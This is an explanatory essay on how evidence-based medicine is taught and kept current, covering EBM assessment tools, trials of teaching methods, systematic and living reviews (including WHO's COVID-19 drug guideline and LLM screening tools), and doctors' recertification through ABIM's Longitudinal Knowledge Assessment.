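The two best-known tests are the Fresno test and the Berlin questionnaire. In the Fresno test, students give written answers based on clinical scenarios. They frame a question, say where they would search and why, explain how they would judge a study and do some calculations. An examiner marks the answers against a scoring guide, for a maximum of 212 points. The Berlin questionnaire has 15 multiple-choice items, mostly on interpreting studies. It is much quicker to mark, but students only have to recognise the right answer and don't have to search for anything.

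*Spotlight on mentoring undergraduate medical students using evidence-based medicine* (Foguem and Manckoundia, 2026) reports results from two studies. In Turkey, 78 students raised their average score on a translated Fresno test from 49.9 to 118.9 during a five-week course. In the United States, 32 students gained an average of 2.8 points on the Berlin questionnaire after a short course. A year later, after using evidence-based medicine on the wards, they were 3.7 points above their starting average. Neither study had a comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from the rest of the students' training or from taking the same kind of test twice.

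Many teachers write their own tests, which makes their results hard to compare. *Methods of teaching evidence-based practice* (Howard, Diug and Ilic, 2022) cites a 2006 review that found more than 100 instruments for assessing evidence-based medicine (EBM), but researchers had properly checked the measurement properties of only two. A 2020 update found six reasonably valid tests, but none covered every aspect of EBM.

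### Do the courses work?

Howard and colleagues found 21 randomised trials of teaching evidence-based medicine, most of them with medical undergraduates. Four of the trials compared the knowledge of students who took a course with that of students who did not, and the students who took the course knew more.

Trials that compared one teaching method with another mostly found no difference, and Howard and colleagues found no method superior overall. In Norway, researchers gave 90 students five three-hour workshops with a tutor and another 85 the same material on a CD. The groups did equally well on knowledge, attitudes and appraisal skills. In Indonesia, students learned as much from newly qualified doctors as from experienced staff. A few trials did find a difference. Canadian students knew more if a librarian sat in on their group sessions, and students in Taiwan benefited slightly from structured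 discussions of cases.

This evidence is fairly weak. Only four of the 21 trials had a low risk of bias. A small trial can easily miss a real difference, and one Japanese comparison had only 17 medical students. In a British trial of a computer session against a lecture, the researchers had to discard 44 questionnaires from the computer group and six from the lecture group. None of the trials followed students over the long term, so nobody knows whether what students learn from either format lasts. A department with little money can still reasonably choose the cheaper one.

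Bala, Poklepović Peričić and colleagues (2021), in *What are the effects of teaching Evidence-Based Health Care (EBHC)*, summarised 22 systematic reviews covering 141 studies. They rated only three of the reviews as high quality and 17 as critically low, meaning that each of the 17 had more than one serious flaw, such as an inadequate search or a failure to assess bias properly. Sixty of the studies appeared in more than one review, so the reviews' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 22 independent reviews would be.

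Knowledge improved at every level of training. Skills improved too, more clearly among undergraduates than among qualified doctors, but attitudes to EBM did not consistently change. For postgraduates, stand-alone courses improved knowledge and skills but not behaviour, while teaching built into clinical work improved all three. Howard and colleagues found no best method, but they counted only randomised trials, and much of the evidence for teaching on the wards comes from weaker designs.

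The results for journal clubs are also mixed. In a journal club, a group meets regularly to discuss a research paper, usually after one member presents it. Teachers can run one with very little preparation, and some used them to discuss preprints during COVID-19. Bala and colleagues found that journal clubs generally improved knowledge but improved skills less consistently. One of their reviews concluded that meeting in person worked better than meeting online, but a randomised trial with 441 residents found no difference.

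A more recent trial, *Effectiveness of clinical integrated short course training of evidence based medicine* (Awedew and Abera, 2023), has the same strengths and weaknesses as most of this research. It randomly assigned 52 residents in Ethiopia to a waiting list or to an online course of four hours a week for four weeks. Those who took the course averaged 66.4 on a knowledge test, compared with 48.4 for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 17.6 points (95% confidence interval 13.9 to 21.3). The course group improved most in judging whether a study was valid and in understanding study designs.

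The gain is large, but the participants were volunteers, and Awedew and Abera analysed only 44 of the 52. They excluded residents who attended less than three weeks of the course, who may well have been the least interested. Several of the p-values for attitudes are also inconsistent with their confidence intervals. Awedew and Abera did not measure whether the residents treated patients differently afterwards.

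Foguem and Manckoundia reviewed EBM teaching during clinical placements. They found 19 studies, and students improved in 15 of the 17 that reported numbers. Several of these followed a single group before and after a course, so they can't separate the effect of the course from everything else students learn on a placement. In some, the students rated their own progress, and one is the reviewers' own study of a geriatric ward in France. Foguem and Manckoundia still call EBM teaching "highly effective". In one of the stronger studies, a randomised trial with 127 American students, a lecture and a self-paced module worked equally well. Both groups improved, but the trial had no untaught group to compare them with.

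### From test scores to patients

Students who do well on the Fresno test may still not look up papers afterwards. Howard and colleagues include an American trial in which 30 trainee physician assistants attended 16 weekly EBM sessions while another 30 waited to start. Those who attended scored higher on the Fresno test and felt more confident, but the two groups did not differ on a scale that measured how they applied EBM with patients. Only five of the 21 trials measured behaviour, and most of those relied on questionnaires that the students filled in themselves.

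Research on teaching EBM to students of nursing and other health professions has the same gap. Nielsen and colleagues found six systematic reviews, all of low quality, and the studies in them rarely measured behaviour or benefits to patients. They also cite an overview of practising professionals, many of whom rated their own EBM skills as moderate or high but did not use them.

Only one of the reviews that Bala and colleagues examined reported better results for patients. The studies in that review measured outcomes such as pressure ulcers, catheter infections and length of hospital stay, and none of them was randomised. Staff typically learned about EBM while working on a project to improve one of these outcomes, so any improvement could have come more from the project than from the EBM teaching.

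The working group had not expected to get this proof. They wrote in 1992 that nobody was likely to run a long-term randomised trial comparing evidence-based with traditional medical education, and acknowledged that promoting EBM without such evidence could look like a contradiction. Their case was that doctors who read research critically should choose better treatments, but they conceded that such persuasive reasoning had often proved wrong in medicine. Their best evidence on keeping up to date was a comparison of graduates from two medical schools.

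### McMaster and Toronto graduates

Shin and colleagues published that comparison in full in 1993. They sent a questionnaire about high blood pressure to family doctors in southern Ontario who had graduated between 1974 and 1985. They drew random samples of 48 graduates from McMaster and 48 from the University of Toronto, which had a traditional curriculum, and 87% of those eligible in each group replied. The researchers analysed the answers without knowing which school each doctor had attended.

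McMaster graduates scored an average of 56 out of 82 (68%) and Toronto graduates 51 (62%), a difference of 5 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 8.2). The McMaster group knew more about when to start treatment and how to help patients keep to it. They also scored higher on the other parts of the questionnaire, but those differences were not statistically significant.

The main weakness is that students had chosen their school. McMaster was known for its unusual course, with few lectures and no conventional exams, which may have attracted people who already liked looking things up. Shin and colleagues tested seven factors that could have affected the scores, and only the medical school made a significant difference. But statistical adjustment can account only for what researchers have measured, and eagerness to learn is hard to measure. The questionnaire also tested only the doctors' knowledge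 and did not measure what they prescribed.

Sackett began teaching critical appraisal around 1980, so many of the McMaster doctors in the sample probably had little of it as students. The survey is therefore better evidence about problem-based learning, McMaster's general teaching method, than about EBM.

Sherbino, Norman and colleagues (2022) describe the method in *Problem-based learning at McMaster's Michael G. DeGroote School of Medicine*. Early in the week, a group of five or six students received a clinical problem and decided what they needed to learn to understand it. They spent the next few days finding the material themselves, then met again to compare and debate what they had found. A tutor guided the discussion but was not there to supply answers. The founders hoped that students who learned this way would keep teaching themselves throughout their careers.

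For nearly 20 years, McMaster assessed students only through their own judgement and that of their peers and tutors. In 1990, its class failed the national licensing exam at five times the average Canadian rate. The next year it introduced a multiple-choice test every four months, and within a year its exam results were similar to other schools'. Neither the students nor their tutors had spotted the gaps in the students' knowledge. This matters for evidence-based medicine because its first step depends on doctors noticing what they don't know. Sherbino and colleagues cite research showing that people judge their own weaknesses poorly and that self-directed learning works when an expert helps them choose what to study.

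Later studies of problem-based learning have been disappointing. Of about 30 systematic reviews, two concluded that it was worse than traditional teaching for acquiring knowledge. In another, graduates rated themselves as better doctors, but their supervisors did not agree. A study of 116 North American medical schools over 11 years found that a problem-based curriculum explained about 1% of the variation in licensing exam results. Sherbino and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't seem to support the method's original promise that it would equip doctors to direct their own learning through a changing career. Their conclusion is more convincing because all of them have championed the method to some degree.

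They also report that researchers have found no general problem-solving skill. People solve problems well in areas where they have experience. If critical appraisal works the same way, a student who is good at judging trials of heart drugs may be much worse at judging a psychiatry study.

### Busy doctors and ready-made summaries

Doctors have little time to appraise papers even when they know how. In 1995, the editors of a new journal, *Evidence Based Medicine*, pointed out that about 20 journals of adult internal medicine had published more than 6,000 articles with abstracts in 1992. A doctor who wanted to keep up would have needed to read about 17 a day. Critics therefore argued that evidence-based medicine suited academics and that working doctors would always depend on summaries.

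EBM's supporters first replied that busy doctors didn't need to read everything and could search only for answers about their own patients. *Evidence based medicine: what it is and what it isn't* (1996) makes this argument and cites audits in which hospital teams had given evidence-based care to the great majority of their patients. The audits are good evidence that ordinary teams can provide such care, but they don't show that the doctors had appraised the research themselves, since a doctor who follows a sound guideline would pass the audit too.

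By 2000, the McMaster group had largely accepted the objection. In *Practitioners of evidence based care*, Guyatt, Meade and colleagues (2000) wrote that "not all clinicians need to appraise evidence from scratch but all need some skills." Guyatt had spent seven years trying to teach every McMaster resident to critique original papers, and concluded that this goal would not be met. In Guyatt's view, doctors need to know the implications of strong and weak evidence, recognise when nobody knows the answer, and understand the size of benefits and harms well enough to discuss them with a patient. In lecture slides, Guyatt adds that very few clinicians read methods and results, but that many still provide good basic evidence-based care.

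This more modest aim fits the evidence better. In a randomised trial in Hong Kong, which Howard and colleagues rate as having a low risk of bias, students reported using evidence more when they had a pocket computer with software for looking it up. A printed card of guidelines also helped, but less. Making evidence easy to reach may improve doctors' habits as much as further training in appraisal.

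Doctors who rely on summaries need someone else to appraise the research and keep the results current, which is the purpose of continually updated reviews. They still need to know where to find summaries, how to tell a careful one from a poor one, and how to check when its authors last searched for studies. *Knowledge, attitudes, and skills towards evidence-based medicine among Palestinian undergraduate medical students* (Karmi, Qawasmeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 709 students recruited through social media groups. While 79% used the research database PubMed and 74% used Google, only 6% used the Cochrane Library, a large collection of systematic reviews. Among students who had received training in evidence-based medicine, 7% used it. Most of the students were searching for individual papers, although appraising papers was the skill they rated lowest.

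## Reviews and guidelines that are updated as evidence arrives

Most medical teachers rely on systematic reviews, and on treatment guidelines based on them, rather than reading every new trial on the topics they teach. One team finds and appraises the studies, and any number of lecturers can use the result. But review teams have found it hard to keep updating their reviews. The nearest equivalent to these reviews in AI safety is the International AI Safety Report.

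### From a question to a conclusion

A review team first writes a protocol, which sets out the question and methods before anyone has seen the results. For a review of whether vitamin C prevents colds, the protocol would define the participants, doses, comparisons and outcomes, and name the databases to search. Deciding these in advance makes it harder for reviewers to leave out an inconvenient trial and find a reason afterwards.

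The search then returns far more records than the team needs. Cochrane is an international network that has published thousands of systematic reviews. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that searches for twelve of them returned 146,276 records, and that the original teams had found 64 eligible studies. Usually two people independently read the titles and abstracts, discard clearly irrelevant records, and then read the remaining papers in full. They extract the results of each eligible study and judge how much its methods could have biased those results.

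If the studies are similar enough, the team combines them in a meta-analysis. In the simplest version, each trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so precise trials count for more. Suppose one small trial finds that a drug prevents 2 events per 100 patients, with a standard error of 1, and a larger trial finds 0.5, with a standard error of 0.5. Their weights are 1 and 4, and the pooled estimate is

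(1 × 2 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 0.8 events per 100 patients

The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 1.7, so the drug might have no effect. Finally, the team rates how certain the evidence is, often with a system called GRADE, and writes a conclusion. A lecturer can teach in one sentence that Cochrane's vitamin C review, which includes more than 29 trials, found good evidence that the vitamin has no important effect on preventing colds.

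### Deciding whether to update

Suppose a third trial of the drug finds a benefit of 1 event per 100 patients, with a standard error of 0.3. Its weight is about 11, more than the other two trials combined. The pooled estimate rises only from 0.8 to 0.9, but the interval narrows to between 0.4 and 1.4, so reviewers can now conclude that the drug works. Another trial as small as the first would carry only 6% of the total weight and would probably change nothing. Reviewers would like to know whether a new trial could change their conclusion before they spend months on an update.

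*When and how to update systematic reviews* (Garner, Hopewell and colleagues, 2016) provides a checklist for deciding when to update a review. The checklist came out of a two-day workshop at McMaster, where the panel thought mechanical rules were unworkable and recommended judging each review separately, in three steps.

The reviewers first ask whether the question still matters. Cochrane is unlikely to update its review of amalgam fillings because dentists are using amalgam less and less. Another question is closed because a review firmly established a combination treatment for malaria, which doctors then adopted worldwide. Citations and downloads give some idea of whether anyone uses a review. If the question matters but the original methods were poor, the panel advises starting again with a new protocol.

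Next, the reviewers look for new studies, new information about old ones, and better methods. Better methods alone can justify an update. A review of iron supplements in places with malaria had found "no significant difference" between iron and placebo, which could have meant only that the evidence was weak. After an update that used GRADE, the reviewers could say with high certainty that iron did not cause extra cases of malaria.

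The last step is to judge whether any of this would change the review's findings or credibility. A trial of two million children did not change the conclusion of a review of deworming programmes, but the reviewers added it because readers would have distrusted the review without it. Researchers have developed statistical tools to predict when new evidence will overturn a conclusion, but Garner and colleagues found little independent validation of them. Even questions that seem settled can reopen. Doctors regarded the benefit of giving steroids in premature labour as proven until a large trial in 2015 found that promoting them in low- and middle-income countries increased newborn deaths.

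The reviewers can then update the review, postpone the update or stop updating it. If they update it, they revise the question and methods before adding studies, and they state what has changed since the previous edition. Garner and colleagues also ask publishers to keep every old version available, which would let a teacher look up what a review said when a lecture was written.

### How Cochrane's rule changed

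Cochrane started publishing reviews in 1995 and expected authors to update them at least once a year. In 2000 it decided this was unsustainable and moved to every two years. That failed as well, and in 2016 Cochrane began to prioritize updates according to need. By 2019 it had no standard interval.

*The epidemiology of systematic review updates* (Bastian, Doust and colleagues, 2019) measured how far Cochrane reviews fell short of a two-year update cycle, which would have meant updating about half the collection each year. Of the 1,532 reviews available at the end of 2002, authors updated 11.3% in 2003. The researchers then followed the 177 reviews that Cochrane had marked as updated in 2003. By the end of 2018, these had a median of three updates, but the median time since the last one was seven years.

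The 2003 updates changed little. The median number of included studies rose from eight to ten, and only five of the 177 updated reviews (2.8%) had a major change in their conclusions.

*Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*, by Bashir, Surian and Dunn, found much the same in a later group of reviews. By June 2017, authors had updated 43% of the Cochrane reviews from 2010. Among the 204 updates that pooled results for a main outcome, 77 added new trials and eight changed a conclusion.

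These figures look low beside Shojania's median of 5.5 years, partly because that study also counted changes in effect size. They also cover only reviews that were updated, so nobody knows how many of the others would have changed if updated.

Updating is still worthwhile, because the few conclusions that change are the ones that could harm patients if left uncorrected, and an update that changes nothing confirms that the old answer holds. But authors were poor at picking out the reviews that needed attention. Bashir and colleagues found no clear evidence that authors updated sooner when new trials had appeared within a year, although only 15 reviews were in that position. The median time to a new search was 48 months for the eight reviews whose conclusions changed, compared with 33 months for the others. Given both studies, a teacher with limited time would do well to check for new evidence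 often and rewrite only when it matters.

### Living reviews

A living review or guideline is one that its authors update continually as new evidence appears. The approach suits important questions where the evidence is uncertain and more studies are expected.

Review authors decide in advance how often to search for new evidence. *Efficacy, safety and policy implications of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer’s disease*, a protocol for a review of Alzheimer's drugs, schedules a search every six months, plus an extra update if regulators approve a drug or a pivotal trial comes out. In *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a protocol for a review of a psychological treatment, the authors plan to search every three months but to add new evidence only if it could substantially change the findings. They will number and date each version and highlight what is new.

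Authors also need a rule for when to stop updating a review. *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, a reporting checklist, has an item where they state their plan for retiring the review or say that they have none. They might retire a review because, for example, the evidence is conclusive, the topic no longer matters to users, no new studies are forthcoming, or there isn't enough money or staff.

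Readers need to know why a review is no longer being updated. Between 2006 and 2019, Cochrane could label a review "stable" if its authors had stopped routine updates but thought it was likely to remain current. Bastian and Hemkens (2019), in *Enough evidence and other endings*, found 507 such reviews. Only 39 had the label because their authors thought new studies wouldn't change the conclusion, and those authors' own ratings of the evidence mostly didn't support that. For about two thirds of the reviews, the authors expected little new research or none for some time. A teacher could easily have taken "stable" to mean "settled". Cochrane has since replaced the label with "no longer being updated", which is more accurate.

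### WHO's guideline on COVID-19 drugs

The World Health Organization (WHO) published the first version of its living guideline on drugs for COVID-19 on 2 September 2020. Agarwal, Hunt and colleagues (2020) published a summary, *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19*, in the medical journal *The BMJ*. A standing committee watches for evidence that might justify new advice. Separate teams keep meta-analyses of the trials up to date, and a panel of clinicians, methods experts and patients turns the results into recommendations. Each recommendation is strong or conditional and carries the date of its last update.

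WHO's living guideline on drugs for covid-19 had gone through fourteen versions by November 2023. They covered 15 drugs, and the panel revised its advice on eight of them, according to Agarwal, Agoritsas and colleagues in *Therapeutics for COVID-19*. The pace varied with the evidence. WHO issued five versions in 2022 and two in 2023, and published the next, *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2025), 21 months after the fourteenth. The journal stopped at the fourteenth version. Its summary is now titled *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19 (2020-2023)*, and a note directs readers to WHO's website for later versions.

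WHO's advice on remdesivir, an antiviral drug, reversed for some patients as evidence arrived. Rochwerg, Agoritsas and colleagues note in *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* that researchers posted a preprint of WHO's own large trial on 15 October 2020. Five weeks later, WHO's guideline panel suggested not using the drug for any COVID-19 patient, however ill. By April 2022, further trials had shown that remdesivir kept some people out of hospital, and the panel suggested it for patients with mild illness who were at high risk of being admitted. In November 2023, the panel added a suggestion against the drug for those at moderate risk and a strong recommendation against it for those at low risk. A lecture slide saying that WHO advised against remdesivir would have been right in 2021 but wrong for some patients a year later.

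Advice can also change without a new trial of the drug. The panel had assumed that patients would care about a treatment only if it cut their risk of hospital admission by at least 6 percentage points. In the fourteenth version it lowered this threshold to 1.5 points, partly because severe outcomes had become rarer. No drug could give a 6-point reduction to someone whose risk was 3%, but a drug that halved that risk would meet the new threshold. For patients at this level of risk, the panel suggested another antiviral, nirmatrelvir with ritonavir.

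Some changes have even less to do with research. NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England, records changes to its COVID-19 drug advice in *Update information*. In February 2026, NICE removed its recommendation on sotrovimab because the manufacturer had stopped supplying it in the UK. A log with dates and reasons is useful because teachers who see only the current list could conclude that the drug had failed.

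### What upkeep costs, and why reviews stop

Few living reviews have had WHO's resources. The overview *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* describes a pilot in which authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours a month on a review, and teams had between three and 300 new records to screen. It also cites a survey of 76 living reviews, which had a median of only two versions each. Of those with a planned schedule, 42% had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update. None had published a retirement notice.

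*Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined 25 reviews that Cochrane had published as living reviews. By June 2023, 13 had received no updates and only four had received more than one. The researchers checked 16 reviews of treatment or prevention against a list of trials kept for Australia's living guidelines. These reviews accounted for 118 relevant trials and were missing another 119. The reviews' authors mostly believed that their conclusions still held, but the researchers did not test this.

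The team interviewed six authors, who had worked on 14 of the reviews between them. Funding had run out, clinicians had gone back to their normal jobs, and screening search results had become a burden. Editorial delays added to these problems. Cochrane published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later. Some authors thought their review needed no more updates but had no way to say so on Cochrane's website. Only one of the 20 reviews still officially living gave readers access to studies found after publication. The other 19 were worse than ordinary reviews in one respect, because the word "living" implied that someone was still checking for new studies.

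### AI tools for screening studies

AI has changed screening more than any other part of this work. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports tests of otto-SR, a system that screens articles, extracts data and assesses bias. It kept 96.7% of eligible studies, while graduate-level researchers kept 81.7%. At those rates, in a review with 50 eligible studies, the system would miss about two and the researchers about nine. Its data extraction was 93.1% accurate, compared with 79.7% for the researchers.

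The developers then used otto-SR to repeat and update the twelve Cochrane reviews with 146,276 records. Price reported in *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews* (2025) that this took two days. The system found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, though some of the extra ones may have been published after the original searches. After two people checked the results, two reviews gained a statistically significant effect and one lost it.

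*Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in an active living review. The model kept every study that the human reviewers eventually included, and it would have cut the screening work by 65% to 85%. Its choices of which abstracts deserved a full reading matched the reviewers' choices less closely, but that matters little if no eligible study is lost. Results depend on the model. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* compared three models on five reviews, and the weakest found 77% to 89% of the relevant studies at the abstract stage.

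This research goes out of date quickly too. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* notes that most published tests used models that newer ones had already overtaken. Cochrane has therefore designed its own trial so that it can add or drop tools along the way. It chose two tools from 48 submissions. The trial compares them with human-only work on about 15 review updates, according to Cochrane's announcement. Cochrane planned to report results in late 2026.

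Faster screening should let authors keep many more reviews current, but it won't remove every delay. Of the 119 trials missing from Cochrane's COVID-19 reviews, 49 came out after the authors had submitted their latest version but before Cochrane published it, so faster screening could not have got them into that version.

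## Accreditation, certificates that expire and repeated testing

A living guideline helps patients only if their doctors read it, so professional boards, licensing authorities and accreditors require doctors and schools to stay up to date. The evidence that doctors' knowledge goes out of date is much stronger than the evidence that these requirements fix the problem.

### Do doctors fall behind?

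Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *Systematic Review*, examined 62 evaluations of how doctors' performance varied with their age or years in practice. In 32 of them (52%), performance fell with experience on every outcome measured. In another 13 (21%), it fell on some outcomes and showed no association on the rest. Thirteen (21%) found no association, two (3%) found that performance rose and then fell, and two (3%) found some improvement with experience.

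All 12 studies that tested doctors' knowledge found this decline, as did 29 of the 43 studies of whether doctors followed accepted standards of care and four of the seven studies of patient outcomes. In a survey of 1,211 doctors about heart attacks, older doctors were less likely than those under 40 to believe in treatments that trials had shown to save lives, and more likely to believe in giving lidocaine as a precaution, which research had discredited.

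Choudhry and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that doctors learn their methods during training and don't regularly replace them. But most of these studies compared doctors of different ages at one point in time. The older doctors had trained before evidence-based medicine was common, so the younger ones might not decline in the same way. Researchers who found no link with age may also have been less likely to publish their results.

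Later research had quite different results. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) covers studies from June 2004, when Choudhry's search ended, to November 2020. Of its 63 evaluations, 27 (43%) found better care from more experienced doctors on at least some measures, 22 (35%) found no association and 14 (22%) found worse care. Experience helped most consistently with safety, particularly in surgery.

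*Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 observational studies covering 7.3 million patients. Older surgeons' patients generally had lower mortality, although results for deaths around the time of the operation were inconsistent. Only three studies covered non-surgical care, and in those, younger doctors' patients seemed to do better. Seven of the 17 studies had a severe or critical risk of bias.

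These reviews conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Choudhry's evidence is strongest on factual knowledge, while much of the later evidence concerns surgery, where practice improves skill. A surgeon could spend 20 years getting safer at an operation without learning that a trial had shown it to be unnecessary. Recertification may also have helped the doctors in the later studies, since more of them probably had certificates that expired, but neither of the later reviews tested this. Either way, age is a poor guide to whether a particular doctor is up to date, which is an argument for testing what doctors know.

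### Reviewing courses and counting hours

In the United States, the Liaison Committee on Medical Education accredits programmes that lead to the MD degree. It requires the faculty to review and revise the curriculum regularly, and normally carries out a full inspection every eight years. Schools take accreditation seriously because graduates of an unaccredited school would struggle to get a licence.

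Accreditation visits are eight years apart, which is longer than a typical systematic review stays current, so an inspection can't catch most outdated lectures. The accreditor instead checks that the school has a committee and a procedure for finding them. Whether the lectures stay current depends on how well the school's staff do that work between visits.

The oldest requirement for qualified doctors is continuing medical education, which consists of courses, conferences and reading that count towards renewing a licence. According to Hudes (2026), in *Did ABIM MOC reform actually fix the problem for physicians*, state medical boards require between 20 and 100 hours per renewal period. Some states require specific topics, such as opioid prescribing or domestic violence. Hudes, a gastroenterologist, considers most of these topics worthwhile but far from specialist practice.

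Hours are easy to count, but they mainly measure attendance. A cardiologist can fill them with familiar topics and never study the ones that have changed. The format matters too. Choudhry and colleagues cite research showing that lectures and printed materials, two of the most common kinds of continuing education, are largely ineffective even under experimental conditions.

### From one exam every ten years to 30 questions a quarter

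Specialist boards also retest doctors. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certifies doctors who specialise in adult medicine. Certification is separate from a licence, and the law doesn't require it, but many hospitals and insurers do. Certificates that ABIM issued before 1990 never expire, but doctors certified since then must be assessed periodically to stay certified.

ABIM is one of 24 boards in the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS). According to ABMS (2024), recertification before 2000 meant a single exam every ten years. The boards then adopted Maintenance of Certification (MOC), a broader programme that still centred on the exam. A doctor who passed in 2005 could go until 2015 without being tested on anything discovered in between.

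In 2022 ABIM introduced an alternative, the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment. Doctors who choose it receive 30 online questions every quarter, and after answering each one they immediately see an explanation with references to journal articles. That makes 600 questions over five years, and ABIM's *Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment* states that participants must open at least 500 of them. ABIM reports that participants spend less than two minutes on the average question, which comes to under 20 hours for all 600.

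Doctors face consequences much later than they get feedback. ABIM decides whether a doctor has passed only at the end of the fifth year, and anyone who fails can keep the certificate by passing the traditional exam in the sixth. Until then, ABIM lists the doctor as certified as long as they keep up with the questions and meet its other requirements. A doctor with badly outdated knowledge could therefore hold a valid certificate for about six years after starting.

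Doctors prefer the new format. In August 2026 ABIM reported that 85% of those due for an assessment that year had chosen it over the exam, and that more than 92,000 were taking part. In a survey, 95% of respondents felt they had learned something from the questions, and 73% said they had changed how they treated patients or intended to. However, these are self-reports, and some doctors who intended to change may not have done so.

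### What the scores show

In July 2026, Jonathan Vandergrift and colleagues published a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* of 7,089 general internists who had joined the assessment in 2022 or 2023. The study covered 898,365 of these doctors' patients, all aged 67 or over and on the public insurance programme Medicare. The researchers checked whether the patients had received any of 25 low-value services, which are tests and treatments with little or no benefit, such as a head scan for an uncomplicated headache.

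HealthDay (2026) reports that 31.0% of patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter received at least one low-value service in a year, compared with 28.6% of those whose doctors scored in the top quarter. The corresponding rates were 10.4% and 8.7% for diagnostic and preventive tests, 13.8% and 12.3% for cancer screening, and 13.8% and 13.2% for imaging. Much of the difference came from a thyroid hormone test in patients already known to have an underactive thyroid and from prostate cancer screening in men aged 75 and over.

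Almanac's *Low-value Services and Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment Performance* (2026) reports that the overall gap was 2.5 percentage points, or 7.9% in relative terms. If the doctors' knowledge caused the whole gap, about 40 patients would have to move from a low-scoring to a high-scoring doctor to prevent one of them from receiving a low-value service that year. Even the best-informed quarter of doctors gave such services to more than a quarter of their patients, so most of the problem must have other causes.

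The study doesn't show that testing doctors improves their care. The scores came from the first year of the assessment, so they largely reflect what doctors already knew when they joined. All 7,089 doctors took the assessment, so there was no untested group to compare them with. High scorers may also work in practices that discourage unnecessary medical tests, or see patients who ask for fewer of them. The researchers adjusted their figures but may not have accounted for all such differences.

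Vandergrift acknowledges the gap in ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026), where he asks whether doctors who start with low scores will order fewer low-value services if their scores rise. Evidence that they do would help, but a new guideline could cause both changes. A randomised trial would be more convincing. When ABIM introduced the assessment, it could have let a random half of the eligible doctors start a year or two before the others and compared how the two groups treated patients.

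Other studies have the same limitation. ABIM (2025) describes a study of more than 4,000 hospital doctors, in which patients whose doctors scored higher were less likely to die within seven days of admission or to return to hospital within seven days of discharge. A review of 44 studies, covering more than a million doctors, found that doctors with better results in licensing and certification exams tended to prescribe more appropriately and attract fewer complaints. ABIM calls that review independent. ABIM didn't conduct it, but some of the researchers came from the Medical Council of Canada, which runs Canada's licensing exam. The low-value care study had four authors, at least three of whom work for ABIM, and the fourth has received consulting fees from it.

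Together, these studies are decent evidence that exam scores carry information about doctors, and a hospital could reasonably use the scores when hiring. The studies don't show whether making the same doctor sit more tests leads to better treatment.

### Why physicians object

On 21 July 2023, Aaron Goodman, a blood cancer specialist in California, started a petition asking ABIM to end Maintenance of Certification, on the grounds that the programme was burdensome and costly and that there was no good evidence it improved care. The petition gathered nearly 7,500 signatures in ten days (MDedge, *Oncologists challenge 'burdensome' MOC requirements*) and more than 18,000 by 22 August (The Hospitalist). The American Society of Hematology then wrote to ABIM with similar complaints.

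Goodman also objected to doing the same thing twice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reports that the state and the hospital already required continuing education, but that Goodman could still have lost the job without ABIM certification. Hudes makes a similar complaint about licensing in several states, where doctors have to track different deadlines and topics for each licence. Hours that satisfy a state don't automatically count towards ABIM's requirement of 100 points every five years.

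The cost depends heavily on how one values a doctor's time. OncLive's *ASH Contends MOC Revision Process Falls Short* cites an estimate of $40,495 over ten years for specialists in blood diseases and cancer under the old ten-year programme. Richard Baron, then ABIM's president, said the actual cost was about $300 a year and that most of the estimate was for time away from patients, based on 1.25 hours of work a month. If fees make up $3,000 of the total, the estimate values the 150 hours of work over ten years at about $250 each. Baron argued that patients would expect their doctors to spend far more than 1.25 hours a month keeping up, and that nobody in any profession gets paid for all of that time.

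Baron is probably right about what patients expect, but patients would presumably also want doctors to spend the time on something that works. Doctors who find the programme useless would otherwise spend those hours reading about their own patients' conditions. In late 2024, ABIM dropped a rule that doctors had to earn points every two years, conceding that the rule had added no value.

Hudes's sharpest criticism is of the exemption from recertification for doctors certified before 1990. If doctors' knowledge decays, everyone should have to prove that theirs is current, and if it doesn't, nobody should. Choudhry and colleagues had already pointed out in 2005 that the exemption covers the doctors who trained longest ago, whose factual knowledge is the most likely to be out of date. This is a good argument against the exemption, but it doesn't show that recertification fails to help everyone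 else.

Some opponents have gone to court. In January 2026 a federal appeals court refused to rehear psychiatrists' case against their own board's recertification requirement, according to Law360's *Emily Lazarou, et al v. American Board of Psychiatry and Neurology*. *ABIM Lawsuit* (2026), by the American College of Osteopathic Internists (ACOI), one of the plaintiffs, reports that in July another court let a claim proceed that ABIM unlawfully monopolises certification in internal medicine, but dismissed the other claims for now.

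### How a cybersecurity exam changes

Most cybersecurity jobs require no equivalent of a medical licence, but employers often ask for certificates. *Maintaining a Cybersecurity Curriculum* (Knapp, Maurer and Plachkinova, 2017) cites an analysis of job advertisements in which 35% of cybersecurity posts called for one. The best known is the Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP), which the membership association ISC2 awards to people with several years' experience who pass its exam.

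Certification bodies typically start revising an exam by asking a panel of experts to draft a list of the tasks practitioners do. They then survey certificate holders about how often they perform each task and how much it matters. The answers determine how many questions each topic gets.

Suppose the survey gives cloud security 60 points, network security 90 and physical security 50. The total is 200, so their shares of the exam are 30%, 45% and 25%. If cloud security rises to 110 points in the next survey and the others stay the same, the shares become 44%, 36% and 20%. Network security loses nine percentage points even though practitioners need it as much as before. A lecturer who assumes that a topic with a lower weight has become less important could easily be wrong.

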